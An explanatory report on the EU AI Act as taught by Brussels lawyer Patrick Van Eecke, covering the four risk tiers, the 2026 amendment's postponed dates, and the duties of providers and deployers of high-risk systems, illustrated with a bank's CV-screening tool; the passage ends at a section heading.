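# Patrick Van Eecke on the EU AI Act's risk tiers and high-risk obligations

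## Who Patrick Van Eecke is and what the AI Act does

Patrick Van Eecke is a technology lawyer and a partner at the law firm Cooley in Brussels. He advises companies on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and comments on it in webinars, articles and the press. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. It bans a small number of uses, allows others only under strict conditions, and places almost no requirements on most AI software. The law came into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages. In summer 2026, the EU's legislators amended it and postponed the rules on high-risk systems by a year or more.

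Van Eecke co-chairs the global cyber/data/privacy practice at Cooley, a law firm that sells advice on complying with the Act. He has more than 30 years of experience in data protection, cybersecurity, electronic commerce and related fields, and has worked on consulting projects for the European Commission and national governments, according to the biography in Van Eecke and Regenhardt's 2025 slide deck, *Understanding the EU AI Act*. Cooley hired him from DLA Piper, where he held a similar post (Cooley, 2020). He had joined DLA Piper in 2003 from Landwell, a Belgian law firm associated with PwC, according to Global Legal Post's *Cooley hires cybersecurity team from DLA Piper in Brussels*. He also teaches European information and communications law as a professor at the University of Antwerp, according to *Patrick Van Eecke*, a profile by the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

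### His public record

Van Eecke has explained the Act mostly in slides, blog posts and short press comments, nearly always with a co-author or through a journalist. Some of this material is good evidence of what he thinks, but some of it reflects his firm's views instead.

Cooley invited founders and company lawyers to three *AI Talks* webinars in 2025. The announcement of the first lists no speakers. Van Eecke presented the second, in spring, with Bartholomäus Regenhardt, an associate in the Brussels office. Gallego Capdevila and Regenhardt presented the third in July without him. *Understanding the EU AI Act* (Gallego Capdevila and Regenhardt, 2025) reused much of the spring deck, including its one-page summary of the law word for word. The slides therefore show what Van Eecke was content to teach, but they are weak evidence of his personal opinions, since a colleague could present the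 same text. The tone of the spring session may be more his own, because three of its slide titles begin with "Help" (as in "Help, what is an AI System?") and the July presenters dropped all three.

Cooley began a blog series on the Act in July 2024 with *AI Act Enters Into Force*, which Van Eecke signed with five colleagues. He and two colleagues signed a later Cooley post, *EU AI Act*, on who falls under the law. Both posts use "we" for the firm, and readers cannot tell which sentences are his.

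The post that followed the spring webinar, Cooley's *The EU AI Act* (2025), needs more caution. It was published in May under Van Eecke's and Regenhardt's names, but Cooley discloses at the end that AI generated the text from the webinar transcript and a lawyer then reviewed it. Most of it is sound, but it describes the bans of February 2025 as covering "certain high-risk AI practices". This confuses banned practices with high-risk systems, which the Act permits on conditions. It is unclear whether the speakers, the software or the reviewer introduced the error. Cooley's *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, a general page on the firm's website, has no named author and carries a notice that AI may have helped to produce the content. It shows how the firm describes the law but nothing about Van Eecke in particular.

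His article for Law360, a legal news service, is better evidence. In *EU's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes For Cos*, Van Eecke and Eastwood (2025) went through the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, known as the AI Omnibus. Jack Eastwood is an associate at Cooley. According to a note at the end, the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily their employer's. But the article contains few opinions. Most of it describes the proposal, with practical advice to companies at the end, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments later changed that proposal. For instance, the two lawyers reported that generative AI systems already on the market would have until 2 February 2027 to start marking their output as artificial. The final law gives them until 2 December 2026.

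Journalists have quoted Van Eecke on the Act since at least March 2024, when he told Reuters how it might serve as a blueprint for other countries, according to Cooley's *Europe One Step Away From Adopting AI Rules After Lawmakers' Vote* (2024). He discussed the same theme in Law360 that May, according to Cooley's *EU Gives Final Approval to World's First AI Rulebook* (2024). The Financial Times quoted him at least three times in 2025. Cooley's notices of the first two give the subject but none of his words. One of them, *European CEOs Urge Brussels to Halt Landmark AI Act* (2025), concerns an open letter in which company heads asked for a two-year pause, but it does not show whether he agreed with them.

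Two comments from late 2025 have more substance, but they are again largely in Cooley's words. Cooley's *How the EU Botched Its Attempt to Regulate AI* (2025) quotes two of Van Eecke's words and paraphrases the rest. Cooley's *'Pure Regulatory Chaos'* (2025), about a Politico article, does not say who used the phrase in its title, and it may well have been someone other than Van Eecke.

An August 2026 interview lets us check how faithful such summaries are. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) quoted a full sentence from Van Eecke about how messy he finds the law and paraphrased a second remark. Cooley's *Europe's AI Act Gets Real* (2026) repeated both correctly three days later. This single, easy case gives some reason to trust the gist of the firm's other summaries of what he said, but less reason to trust their emphasis.

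### What the Act does

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the AI Omnibus, amends the Act and restates its purpose. The Act is meant to make the EU's internal market work better and to encourage the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, with strong safeguards for people's health, safety and fundamental rights. As an EU regulation, the Act binds companies directly, without the need for national laws to implement it. It also borrows many of its procedures from product safety law, which requires manufacturers to check a product against legal requirements before selling it.

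The Act's risk categories apply to AI systems, meaning software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A program that only executes rules people wrote for it is not an AI system under the Act. Van Eecke and Regenhardt give an example from the Commission's guidelines, a chess program that assesses positions by fixed rules and never learns from data.

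A company's obligations depend first on its role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. Cooley illustrates the difference with an example from the Commission, in which the company that develops a CV-screening tool is its provider and the bank that buys the tool and uses it on job applications is a deployer. If the bank instead commissioned the tool from a contractor and put it into service under the bank's own name, the bank would also be its provider.

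On the scope slide of their spring 2025 deck, Van Eecke and Regenhardt describe a provider a little loosely, as anyone who "develops, sells or puts into service" a system. Read literally, that would include resellers. Under the Act, a company that only passes on another firm's system is a distributor, or an importer if it is the first to bring a foreign firm's system into the EU, and each has separate duties. A later slide has the full definition, which includes the condition about the provider's own name and is the one to use. One more role, the product manufacturer, covers companies such as a carmaker that sells cars with built-in AI-based driver assistance.

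The Act applies well beyond the EU. It covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and any deployer established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries when the system's output is used in the EU. A recruiter in New York whose software ranks candidates for a job in Paris would probably have to comply, even though the software never left the United States. Van Eecke's co-written post lists these conditions correctly, but its table of definitions wrongly combines two of them, implying that a provider that sells into the EU is covered only if the output is also used there.

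The AI Act's main exceptions are systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, systems that exist solely for scientific research, and research and testing before a product reaches the market. The Act also exempts private, non-professional use, and it exempts free and open-source software unless that software is subject to the bans, high-risk requirements or disclosure duties.

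The Act applies so broadly that Van Eecke and his co-authors, in the first post of Cooley's series in July 2024, expected "almost every single organization" developing or using AI to need to comply. That is close to right about the Act's scope but would mislead as a forecast of workload. An office whose only AI is a spam filter has little to do beyond Article 4, which requires it to support its staff's AI literacy (roughly, their ability to use AI with some understanding of what it does). Since the 2026 amendment, companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, only to take measures that help it develop.

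A company's obligations under the Act depend mostly on how risky the AI system is. In both the 2024 post and the 2025 slides, Van Eecke and his colleagues explain that the rules get stricter as a system poses more danger to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy or the rule of law. They name four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Obligations also depend on the company's role. If the CV tool counts as high-risk, its provider has to show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it, while the bank has fewer duties, which concern how it uses the tool. The most serious violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

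General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come under separate rules that have applied since August 2025. These rules cover documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, large-scale risks to society.

### When the rules apply

The original Act had a general starting date of 2 August 2026, though some provisions started earlier and others later. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III would otherwise have applied. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as those in education or migration. Annex I lists the product safety laws that bring AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, into the high-risk category.

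| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, except 2 December 2026 for two added bans |
| Disclosure duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except 2 December 2026 for marking the output of generative systems already on the market |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

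The current dates come from the amending law published in the EU's Official Journal, and they match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, confirms the one-year shift for regulated products. The two added bans cover AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent and those that generate child sexual abuse material. In early December 2026, the provisions in the first two rows apply and those in the last two do not.

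Van Eecke's own timeline slide predates the amendment and gives the original dates. The start dates were correct at the time, but two entries contain mistakes. The August 2027 entry refers to high-risk systems in "Annex III regulated products", where the Act means Annex I. A company that relied on this label could have scheduled compliance for an Annex III system, such as recruitment software, a year too late. The August 2030 entry, which gives the deadline for older high-risk systems used by public authorities, covers systems on the market before 2 August 2024. The cutoff in the original Act was 2 August 2026, the day the high-risk rules were due to start. The July presenters repeated both mistakes.

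The Law360 article's advice to plan for an early start of the high-risk rules made sense in December 2025 but is now obsolete. Under the proposal that Van Eecke and Eastwood described, the rules would have started six or twelve months after the Commission found that adequate standards or other support existed, and no later than 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The legislators kept those two dates but removed the possibility of an earlier start.

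If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant start date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Van Eecke and Eastwood expected this exemption, which was already in the proposal, to encourage most businesses to launch products before the deadline. For Annex III systems, the postponement has given businesses sixteen more months to do so.

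## How he sorts AI systems into four risk tiers

In spring 2025, Van Eecke and Regenhardt taught companies to work out which risk tier their software belongs to by answering five questions on two slides. The closing checklist covers whether the software is an AI system, what role the company has and whether it risks engaging in a prohibited practice. A decision tree on transparency then covers whether the system is high-risk and whether the disclosure duties of Article 50 apply.

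### Is it an AI system?

Many companies get stuck here. The two lawyers list the question among the issues that companies often faced after the first rules took effect, and the AI-drafted post about their webinar, published by Cooley, calls the definition a persistent challenge. Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system through seven elements:

1. It is machine-based.
2. It operates with some autonomy, the degree of which can vary.
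3. It may adapt after deployment.
4. It has explicit or implicit objectives.
5. It makes inferences from the input it receives.
6. What it infers is how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. Those outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

The 2026 amendment did not change this definition, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Because the third element uses the word "may", a system that never changes after release can still qualify. Inference is the main feature that separates AI from ordinary rule-following software.

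The Commission published 12 pages of guidelines on the definition in February 2025. On their slides, Van Eecke and his colleague stress that companies should weigh the seven elements together and judge each system by its own characteristics. An element can also be present while developers build a system but absent once customers use it. For example, a model may learn during training and stay frozen afterwards. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission had approved the guidelines but not formally adopted them when the lawyers gave their webinar, and has since adopted them, according to its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

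The 2025 guidelines exclude four kinds of software, and the slides have an example of each. The first is software that improves or speeds up established mathematical optimisation, such as a satellite system that allocates bandwidth. The second is basic data processing, such as a program that checks survey results for statistical significance. The third is classical heuristics, such as the chess program mentioned earlier, and the fourth is very simple prediction, such as a tool that always forecasts a share price at its historical average.

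These exclusions are less clear-cut than they look. The entry on optimisation mentions logistic regression, a standard statistical method that lenders also use to calculate credit scores. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, so a lender would be unwise to rely on that entry alone.

Below the four exclusions, Van Eecke and his co-presenter ask whether there is an "AI washing" risk. In the post, the term means marketing products as AI when they may not be. Such a label cannot turn an ordinary program into an AI system under the Act. But a system's intended purpose under the Act depends partly on the provider's promotional material, so careless marketing can help push a real AI system into the high-risk tier.

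Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, has the opposite worry. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that the definition covers nearly all software because it sets no minimum level of autonomy and makes adaptiveness optional. The Commission's exclusions, published after his paper, address part of this objection, but they appear in a document that does not bind the courts.

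### What is the company's role, and is the practice prohibited?

A company's role affects its duties more than it affects the system's tier, but a change in tier can also change the company's role. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the obligations of a provider. An employer that set up a general writing assistant to rank job applicants would probably be in this position.

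The top tier consists of the practices that Article 5 bans. Eight bans have applied since February 2025:

- harmful manipulation or deception
- harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or social or economic situation
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
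- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live remote biometric identification by the police in public places, with narrow exceptions such as the search for an abducted person

Van Eecke's examples come from separate Commission guidelines on the bans. They include a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a friend or relative in a scam, and an app that keeps young users dependent through addictive rewards. The slide lists the chatbot under "subliminal techniques", but that label is too narrow because the victim consciously hears the voice. The ban applies because it also covers purposefully deceptive techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

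His credit-agency example shows that a banned use of AI can be close to a permitted one. A private agency uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness and decides who should get a housing loan "based on unrelated personal characteristics". The slide presents this as social scoring, which the Act bans. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that any system intended to assess individuals' creditworthiness is otherwise high-risk, and therefore legal under conditions. Tools that only detect financial fraud are exempt from the high-risk tier. An agency that relied on income and repayment history would normally be in that tier. If it used the same software for the same purpose but added, say, data on how applicants behave on social media, its system could be banned.

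But the slide leaves out some of the conditions. Social scoring under Article 5 means evaluating or classifying people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to bad treatment that is unrelated to the context of the original data, unjustified or disproportionate. Unrelated data is a strong warning sign, but a company should check the practice against the full text. His other example of social scoring, an insurer that sets life insurance premiums using irrelevant spending data from a bank, needs the same check. AI that prices life insurance for individuals is also on the high-risk list.

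The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists the two bans added in 2026, on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, as a single ninth prohibition. Van Eecke and Regenhardt pointed out in a post for Cooley that summer that neither ban exempts systems already on the market.

The post also correctly explains that the new bans treat providers and deployers differently. A provider may not market a system intended to generate such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generates it without significant technical modification. So a general image generator can fall under the ban because of its provider's negligence, even if nobody designed it for this purpose. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to produce the material on purpose. According to the recitals, or explanatory preamble, to the European Parliament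 and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), accidental generation by a deployer does not count, and the ban on intimate content excludes cartoonish depictions.

### Is the system high-risk?

The decision tree has a single yes-or-no box for whether a system is high-risk, but a company needs to check two annexes and an exemption to answer it. The timeline slide's phrase "Annex III regulated products" makes the two annexes harder to tell apart.

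Annex I covers regulated products. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of the safety laws listed there, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. The Commission's overview page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

The amendment narrowed the definition of "safety component". AI that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The legislators explained that the old definition could have classed more systems as high-risk than the Act's approach justified.

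Lawyers have summarised this change with varying care. Lexgo's *AI Act reloaded* (2026), by two lawyers at Stibbe, at one point describes a safety component as only a system intended to prevent or reduce risks, which leaves out systems that are dangerous when they fail, though it mentions them a paragraph later. ADVANT Nctm give examples of these systems from the Commission's draft, such as AI that operates lift doors. Van Eecke and Regenhardt include these systems in their summary. They also note that the amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's high-risk rules do not apply directly, so AI in machines will mainly have to meet the EU's machinery law.

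Annex III covers sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count, so an AI tool for planning an office party is not covered, even though it loosely relates to employment.

Even a listed use can escape the high-risk tier. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, and a provider can rely on this if the system does at least one of four things. The examples come from the European Commission's draft:

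- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level.
- It improves the result of completed human work, for instance by flagging contradictions in a finished document.
- It detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

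The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which are always high-risk if their use is in Annex III. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability, health or performance at work. Merely grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The Commission's draft describes a tool that looks for odd patterns in a company's past hiring decisions. The tool is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, though it might otherwise qualify for the exemption.

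Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. According to Van Eecke and Regenhardt's 2026 post on the final law, the Parliament and the member states refused and only simplified the procedure.

In the European Commission's view, adding a human to the process does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk tier. Under the draft, if a provider presents a general-purpose tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the tool's intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. This could affect many general AI assistants, and it is one of the points where the final wording matters most.

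The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but it released only a draft, on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, the draft still appears to be the latest version. Like the guidelines on the definition, the final text will not be binding.

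### Do the disclosure duties apply?

Article 50 is about telling people that they are dealing with AI. Providers must make sure a chatbot's users know it is a machine, unless this is obvious, and must mark the output of generative systems as artificial. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, among other things. Systems that have these duties but no high-risk obligations are usually called "limited risk".

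Van Eecke and Regenhardt's decision tree first separates AI systems from general-purpose models. Providers of general-purpose models follow the documentation rules of Article 53. For an AI system, the company asks whether it is high-risk and then, whatever the answer, whether Article 50 covers its use. A high-risk system that Article 50 covers must meet both the disclosure duties of that article and the high-risk transparency rules of Article 13, which mainly concern information for deployers. If Article 50 does not cover it, only Article 13 applies. A system that is not high-risk has only the Article 50 duties if that article covers it, and no transparency duties otherwise.

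The tree is more accurate than the pyramid EU institutions use, in which each system seems to sit on exactly one level. Emotion recognition outside work and education, for example, is high-risk, and the deployer must also inform the people exposed to it.

The tree could mislead companies where it makes them choose between "AI system" and "GPAI model". A company that develops a large language model and sells a chatbot built on it has to follow both branches.

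All remaining systems are minimal risk. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) labels this tier "not regulated" in its pyramid, which is nearly right, although the duty to support staff's AI literacy still applies.

### A hiring department as an example

Suppose a bank buys a tool that screens CVs. If the tool only rejects applications that lack a keyword chosen by the recruiter, it may not be an AI system. If it has learned from past hires and ranks new candidates, it is an AI system, and it is high-risk because Annex III lists systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. In one of its examples, the European Commission considers a tool that produces a "top 5 candidates" list high-risk even though recruiters can override it. A tool that only converts CVs to another file format could use the exemption from high-risk classification.

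Now the supplier adds a feature that watches video interviews and infers whether candidates are nervous or enthusiastic. Van Eecke's slide lists emotion recognition during recruitment as prohibited, without qualification. Article 5 mentions the "workplace" but not applicants, so the ban's application here depends on the Commission's interpretation, though it is the safe assumption. A feature that judged mood only from the wording of a cover letter might escape the ban, since the Act defines emotion recognition systems as working from biometric data such as facial images. The tool would still be high-risk because it evaluates candidates.

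The bank also has a chatbot that tells applicants about opening hours, deadlines and required documents. It is limited risk, and applicants must be told that they are talking to a machine. If it started scoring their answers, it would become high risk, and the disclosure duty would still apply.

The spam filter on the recruitment inbox is minimal risk, although it could delete a good application by mistake and lose the applicant the job, just as the CV tool could by ranking someone last. The filter is classified differently because its intended purpose is not to select staff.

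### Are the tiers really based on risk?

Ebers supports risk-based regulation, but argues that the Act sorts systems by fixed categories and rarely looks at the danger of a particular system. He discloses that his paper received support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association. This support is a reason to read his complaints about over-regulation with some care, though he also complains about under-regulation.

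Ebers argues that Annex III covers some harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicates or polishes language, because of where companies use them. Their providers then have to show that an exemption applies. Meanwhile, a health app that does not legally count as a medical device may pose real risks to patients yet face few rules. Ebers also finds little evidence behind the categories. The Act has criteria for changing Annex III, including the severity of the harm and how easily people can avoid the system, but the legislators never showed how they applied such criteria to the original list. He sees the result as a political compromise that gives too little weight to the benefits of AI.

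His more basic objection is that risk regulation accepts some harm in exchange for benefits to society, whereas an action either violates a fundamental right or does not. A scale from minimal to high risk therefore suits product safety better than discrimination. The Act partly avoids this problem because a high-risk system that meets all the Act's requirements must still comply with other laws, including those against discrimination.

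The Commission's draft supports Ebers on his main point. To qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption, a system has to meet one of the four conditions, and there is no separate assessment of how dangerous it is. A CV-ranking tool would still be high-risk even if its provider had excellent evidence that it was fair and accurate. The duplicate finder is a weaker example. The Act's recitals name duplicate detection as a narrow procedural task, so its provider faces some paperwork but not the full set of high-risk duties.

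There is still a good case for fixed lists. The European Commission argues that an exhaustive list keeps the rules targeted, keeps most systems in the eight areas out of the high-risk tier and has the same effect in every member state. With a list, a company can also find out its system's tier before it spends money on development. If the tier depended on each system's actual risk, someone would have to measure that risk first. This would usually be the provider, which has an interest in a low result, and authorities in 27 countries might disagree with it in different ways. The data needed to measure discrimination in hiring often exists only after many people have used the system.

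Van Eecke and Regenhardt describe the Act's aim correctly when they tell companies that higher risk means stricter rules, but a company's tier does not measure how dangerous its product is. The Commission has to review Annex III every year and can add, modify or remove uses without a new law, and Ebers puts much of his hope in these powers. But the Commission can add a use only within the eight existing areas, so it probably could not add the unregulated health app in his example unless the app fitted one of them. Any new area would need another act of the Parliament and the member states.

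## What providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do

Van Eecke has said little in public about these duties. The fullest list under his name is a paragraph in Cooley's *EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), which he signed with two colleagues just after EU negotiators reached a political deal and before they released the text. It lists risk-mitigation systems, high-quality data, activity logs, detailed documentation, clear information for users, human oversight and a conformity assessment before sale. All of these are in the final Act. The paragraph leaves out accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, registration and monitoring after sale, and it does not separate the provider's duties from the deployer's. It also applies the duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights more broadly than the Act does.

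His later work adds little about these duties. The 2024 posts cover roles and fines, and the spring 2025 slides mention only one article on high-risk duties, Article 13. In December 2025 he and Eastwood summarised the proposed changes to several duties. A description of the duties themselves has to rely on the Act. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026) reproduces the wording of the 2026 amendments.

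### What the provider has to build and document

Take the maker of the CV-screening tool that ranks job applicants. These duties will bind it from 2 December 2027.

Article 9 requires a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them both for normal use and for misuse it can reasonably foresee. It must then remove or reduce each risk through design where technically feasible, control what it cannot remove, and inform or train deployers about the rest. The CV tool, for example, might rank women lower because most past hires were men. A recruiter with 2,000 applications could also foreseeably misuse it by reading only the top twenty. The provider must judge any remaining risk to be "acceptable".

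Under Article 10, the data for training, validating and testing the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the setting where customers will use the system, so a company that trained its tool on American CVs would have to consider whether that data suits hiring in Belgium. The provider must also look for and correct biases that could lead to discrimination.

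To find out whether the CV tool puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage, its provider needs to know which candidates belong to that minority, but data protection law restricts the use of such information. Article 4a, which replaced an older paragraph in 2026, allows its use if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must limit access to the data, not share it, and delete it after correcting the bias. Van Eecke and Eastwood reported that the Commission wanted to extend this permission to all providers and deployers. The final law does so, but only where the processing is strictly necessary and the suspected bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. The bank that buys the CV tool could therefore run its own bias test, though Article 4a does not require it to.

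Article 11 requires technical documentation that lets an authority judge whether the system complies. It covers the design, data, tests and oversight measures, among other things, and the provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. For the CV tool, a useful log would show which version of the model ranked which applicants, and when.

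Under Article 13, the provider must write instructions for the deployer that cover the system's purpose, how accurate it is, when it may create risks and how to interpret its output. Where appropriate, they also cover how well it works for particular groups of people. These instructions are for the bank, and the applicant may never see them. Cooley's AI-drafted post about the spring webinar compares the information that system providers owe to users with privacy notices in data protection law, which is misleading for Article 13 because a privacy notice is for the person whose data a company processes.

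Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. A CV tool that deleted low-ranked applications before anyone could open them would be hard to defend under this article. The law is stricter for remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

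Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For example, the maker of a tool that reads CVs would need to consider that some applicants hide text only software can read. If a system also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the relevant requirements there, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

Finally, Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling, incident reporting and who on staff is responsible for what. This is often the largest organisational change for a young software company, because it affects how the whole company works and not just one product.

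### Who checks the system before sale

In most cases, the provider assesses whether its own system complies. Article 43 prescribes "internal control" for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, which means no authority or outside body approves the assessment. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements above. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system match the documentation.

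Biometric systems are the exception. A provider of emotion recognition software for shops, for example, can choose between internal control and an outside assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission may adopt in their place. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for such checks. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority does the outside assessment instead.

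Van Eecke and Eastwood pointed out that the Commission could test some providers' systems before sale. The adopted law keeps this testing for high-risk systems that need an outside assessment and fall under the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. But the Commission must entrust the tests to notified bodies, which the provider pays. The AI Office mostly doesn't oversee AI in regulated products, so this should mainly affect biometric systems a company has built on its own general-purpose model.

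Once the CV tool has passed, its maker signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the symbol that a product meets EU requirements. Article 16, whose current wording is in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also requires the maker to put its name and contact address on the tool or in the accompanying documents. The maker then registers itself and the tool in an EU database, which is the only filing it has to make without being asked. It keeps the technical documentation and the declaration in its own archive until an authority requests them. Most of the database will be public, so a rejected applicant could look up the tool's stated purpose and instructions for use.

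A provider that substantially changes its system must repeat the assessment. Changes that a learning system makes to itself do not count as substantial if the provider planned for them and documented them at the first assessment.

### After the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs in use, following a written plan. The Commission was originally going to impose a template for this plan, but the template will now be optional, as Van Eecke and Eastwood expected. According to Steptoe, the Commission must publish it, with guidance, by 2 September 2027. That gives providers of Annex III systems three months to use it before their duties start.

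If the provider learns of a defect, it must correct the system, disable it or take it off the market. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the CV tool's maker could have to report it if the tool illegally discriminated against older applicants, even though nobody was physically hurt.

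### Relief for smaller firms and regulated products

Smaller firms must meet the same technical requirements as larger ones but may do less paperwork. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The amendment extended some of their privileges to "small mid-caps", which exceed those limits but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Both groups may provide their technical documentation on a short form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. An SME with no partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of its quality management system, which only microenterprises could do before. Van Eecke and Eastwood's summary of the proposal still holds for the final law on these points.

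For AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys, the provider instead uses the assessment procedure of the product law, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements. The amendment made this easier in two ways. First, a manufacturer that may assess its own product under the product law because it follows harmonised standards can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI, provided it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. Second, the Commission can limit a duty in the AI Act where a product law already protects people at least as well. It must adopt the details by 2 August 2027.

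Some products, probably including toys that recognise children's emotions, also fall under Annex III. Van Eecke and Eastwood reported that the product law's procedure takes precedence in such cases. None of this applies to the CV tool, because it is not part of a regulated product.

### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the bank's duties under Article 26 of the Act. The bank must use the CV tool according to its instructions and monitor how it works. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a junior recruiter who may not depart from the ranking would not be enough. To the extent that the bank controls the input, it must ensure that the input is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. For example, it should not rank candidates against an outdated job description.

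If the bank has reason to think that the tool poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authority. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months may be too short, since a discrimination case can start later, and a careful employer would keep the logs longer if data protection law allows.

As an employer, the bank must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the bank to explain the tool's role in the decision and the main reasons for the decision, if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

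The bank does not have to file a conformity assessment or repeat the provider's tests. Only public bodies have to register their use of a high-risk system.

### Who owes a fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires fundamental rights impact assessments only from certain deployers, and only for Annex III systems outside critical infrastructure. These deployers are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess individuals' creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance for them. Cooley's 2023 post describes the duty too broadly when it states that high-risk systems "must undergo mandatory fundamental rights impact assessments". Its introduction mentions only "certain AI systems", but the main text and the table apply the duty to all high-risk systems.

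So the bank doesn't have to do this assessment for its CV tool, unless it counts as a provider of public services. If it also uses AI to decide who gets a loan, it must do one for that system. A city council that bought the same CV tool for hiring would have to do one.

The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may affect, and what harm it could do to them. It also describes how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong, including how those affected can complain. The deployer completes the assessment before first using the system and notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Much of this overlaps with the impact assessment that data protection law often requires. Since the 2026 amendment, deployers may refer to or copy the relevant parts of that data protection assessment. The AI Office has to supply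 a questionnaire.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

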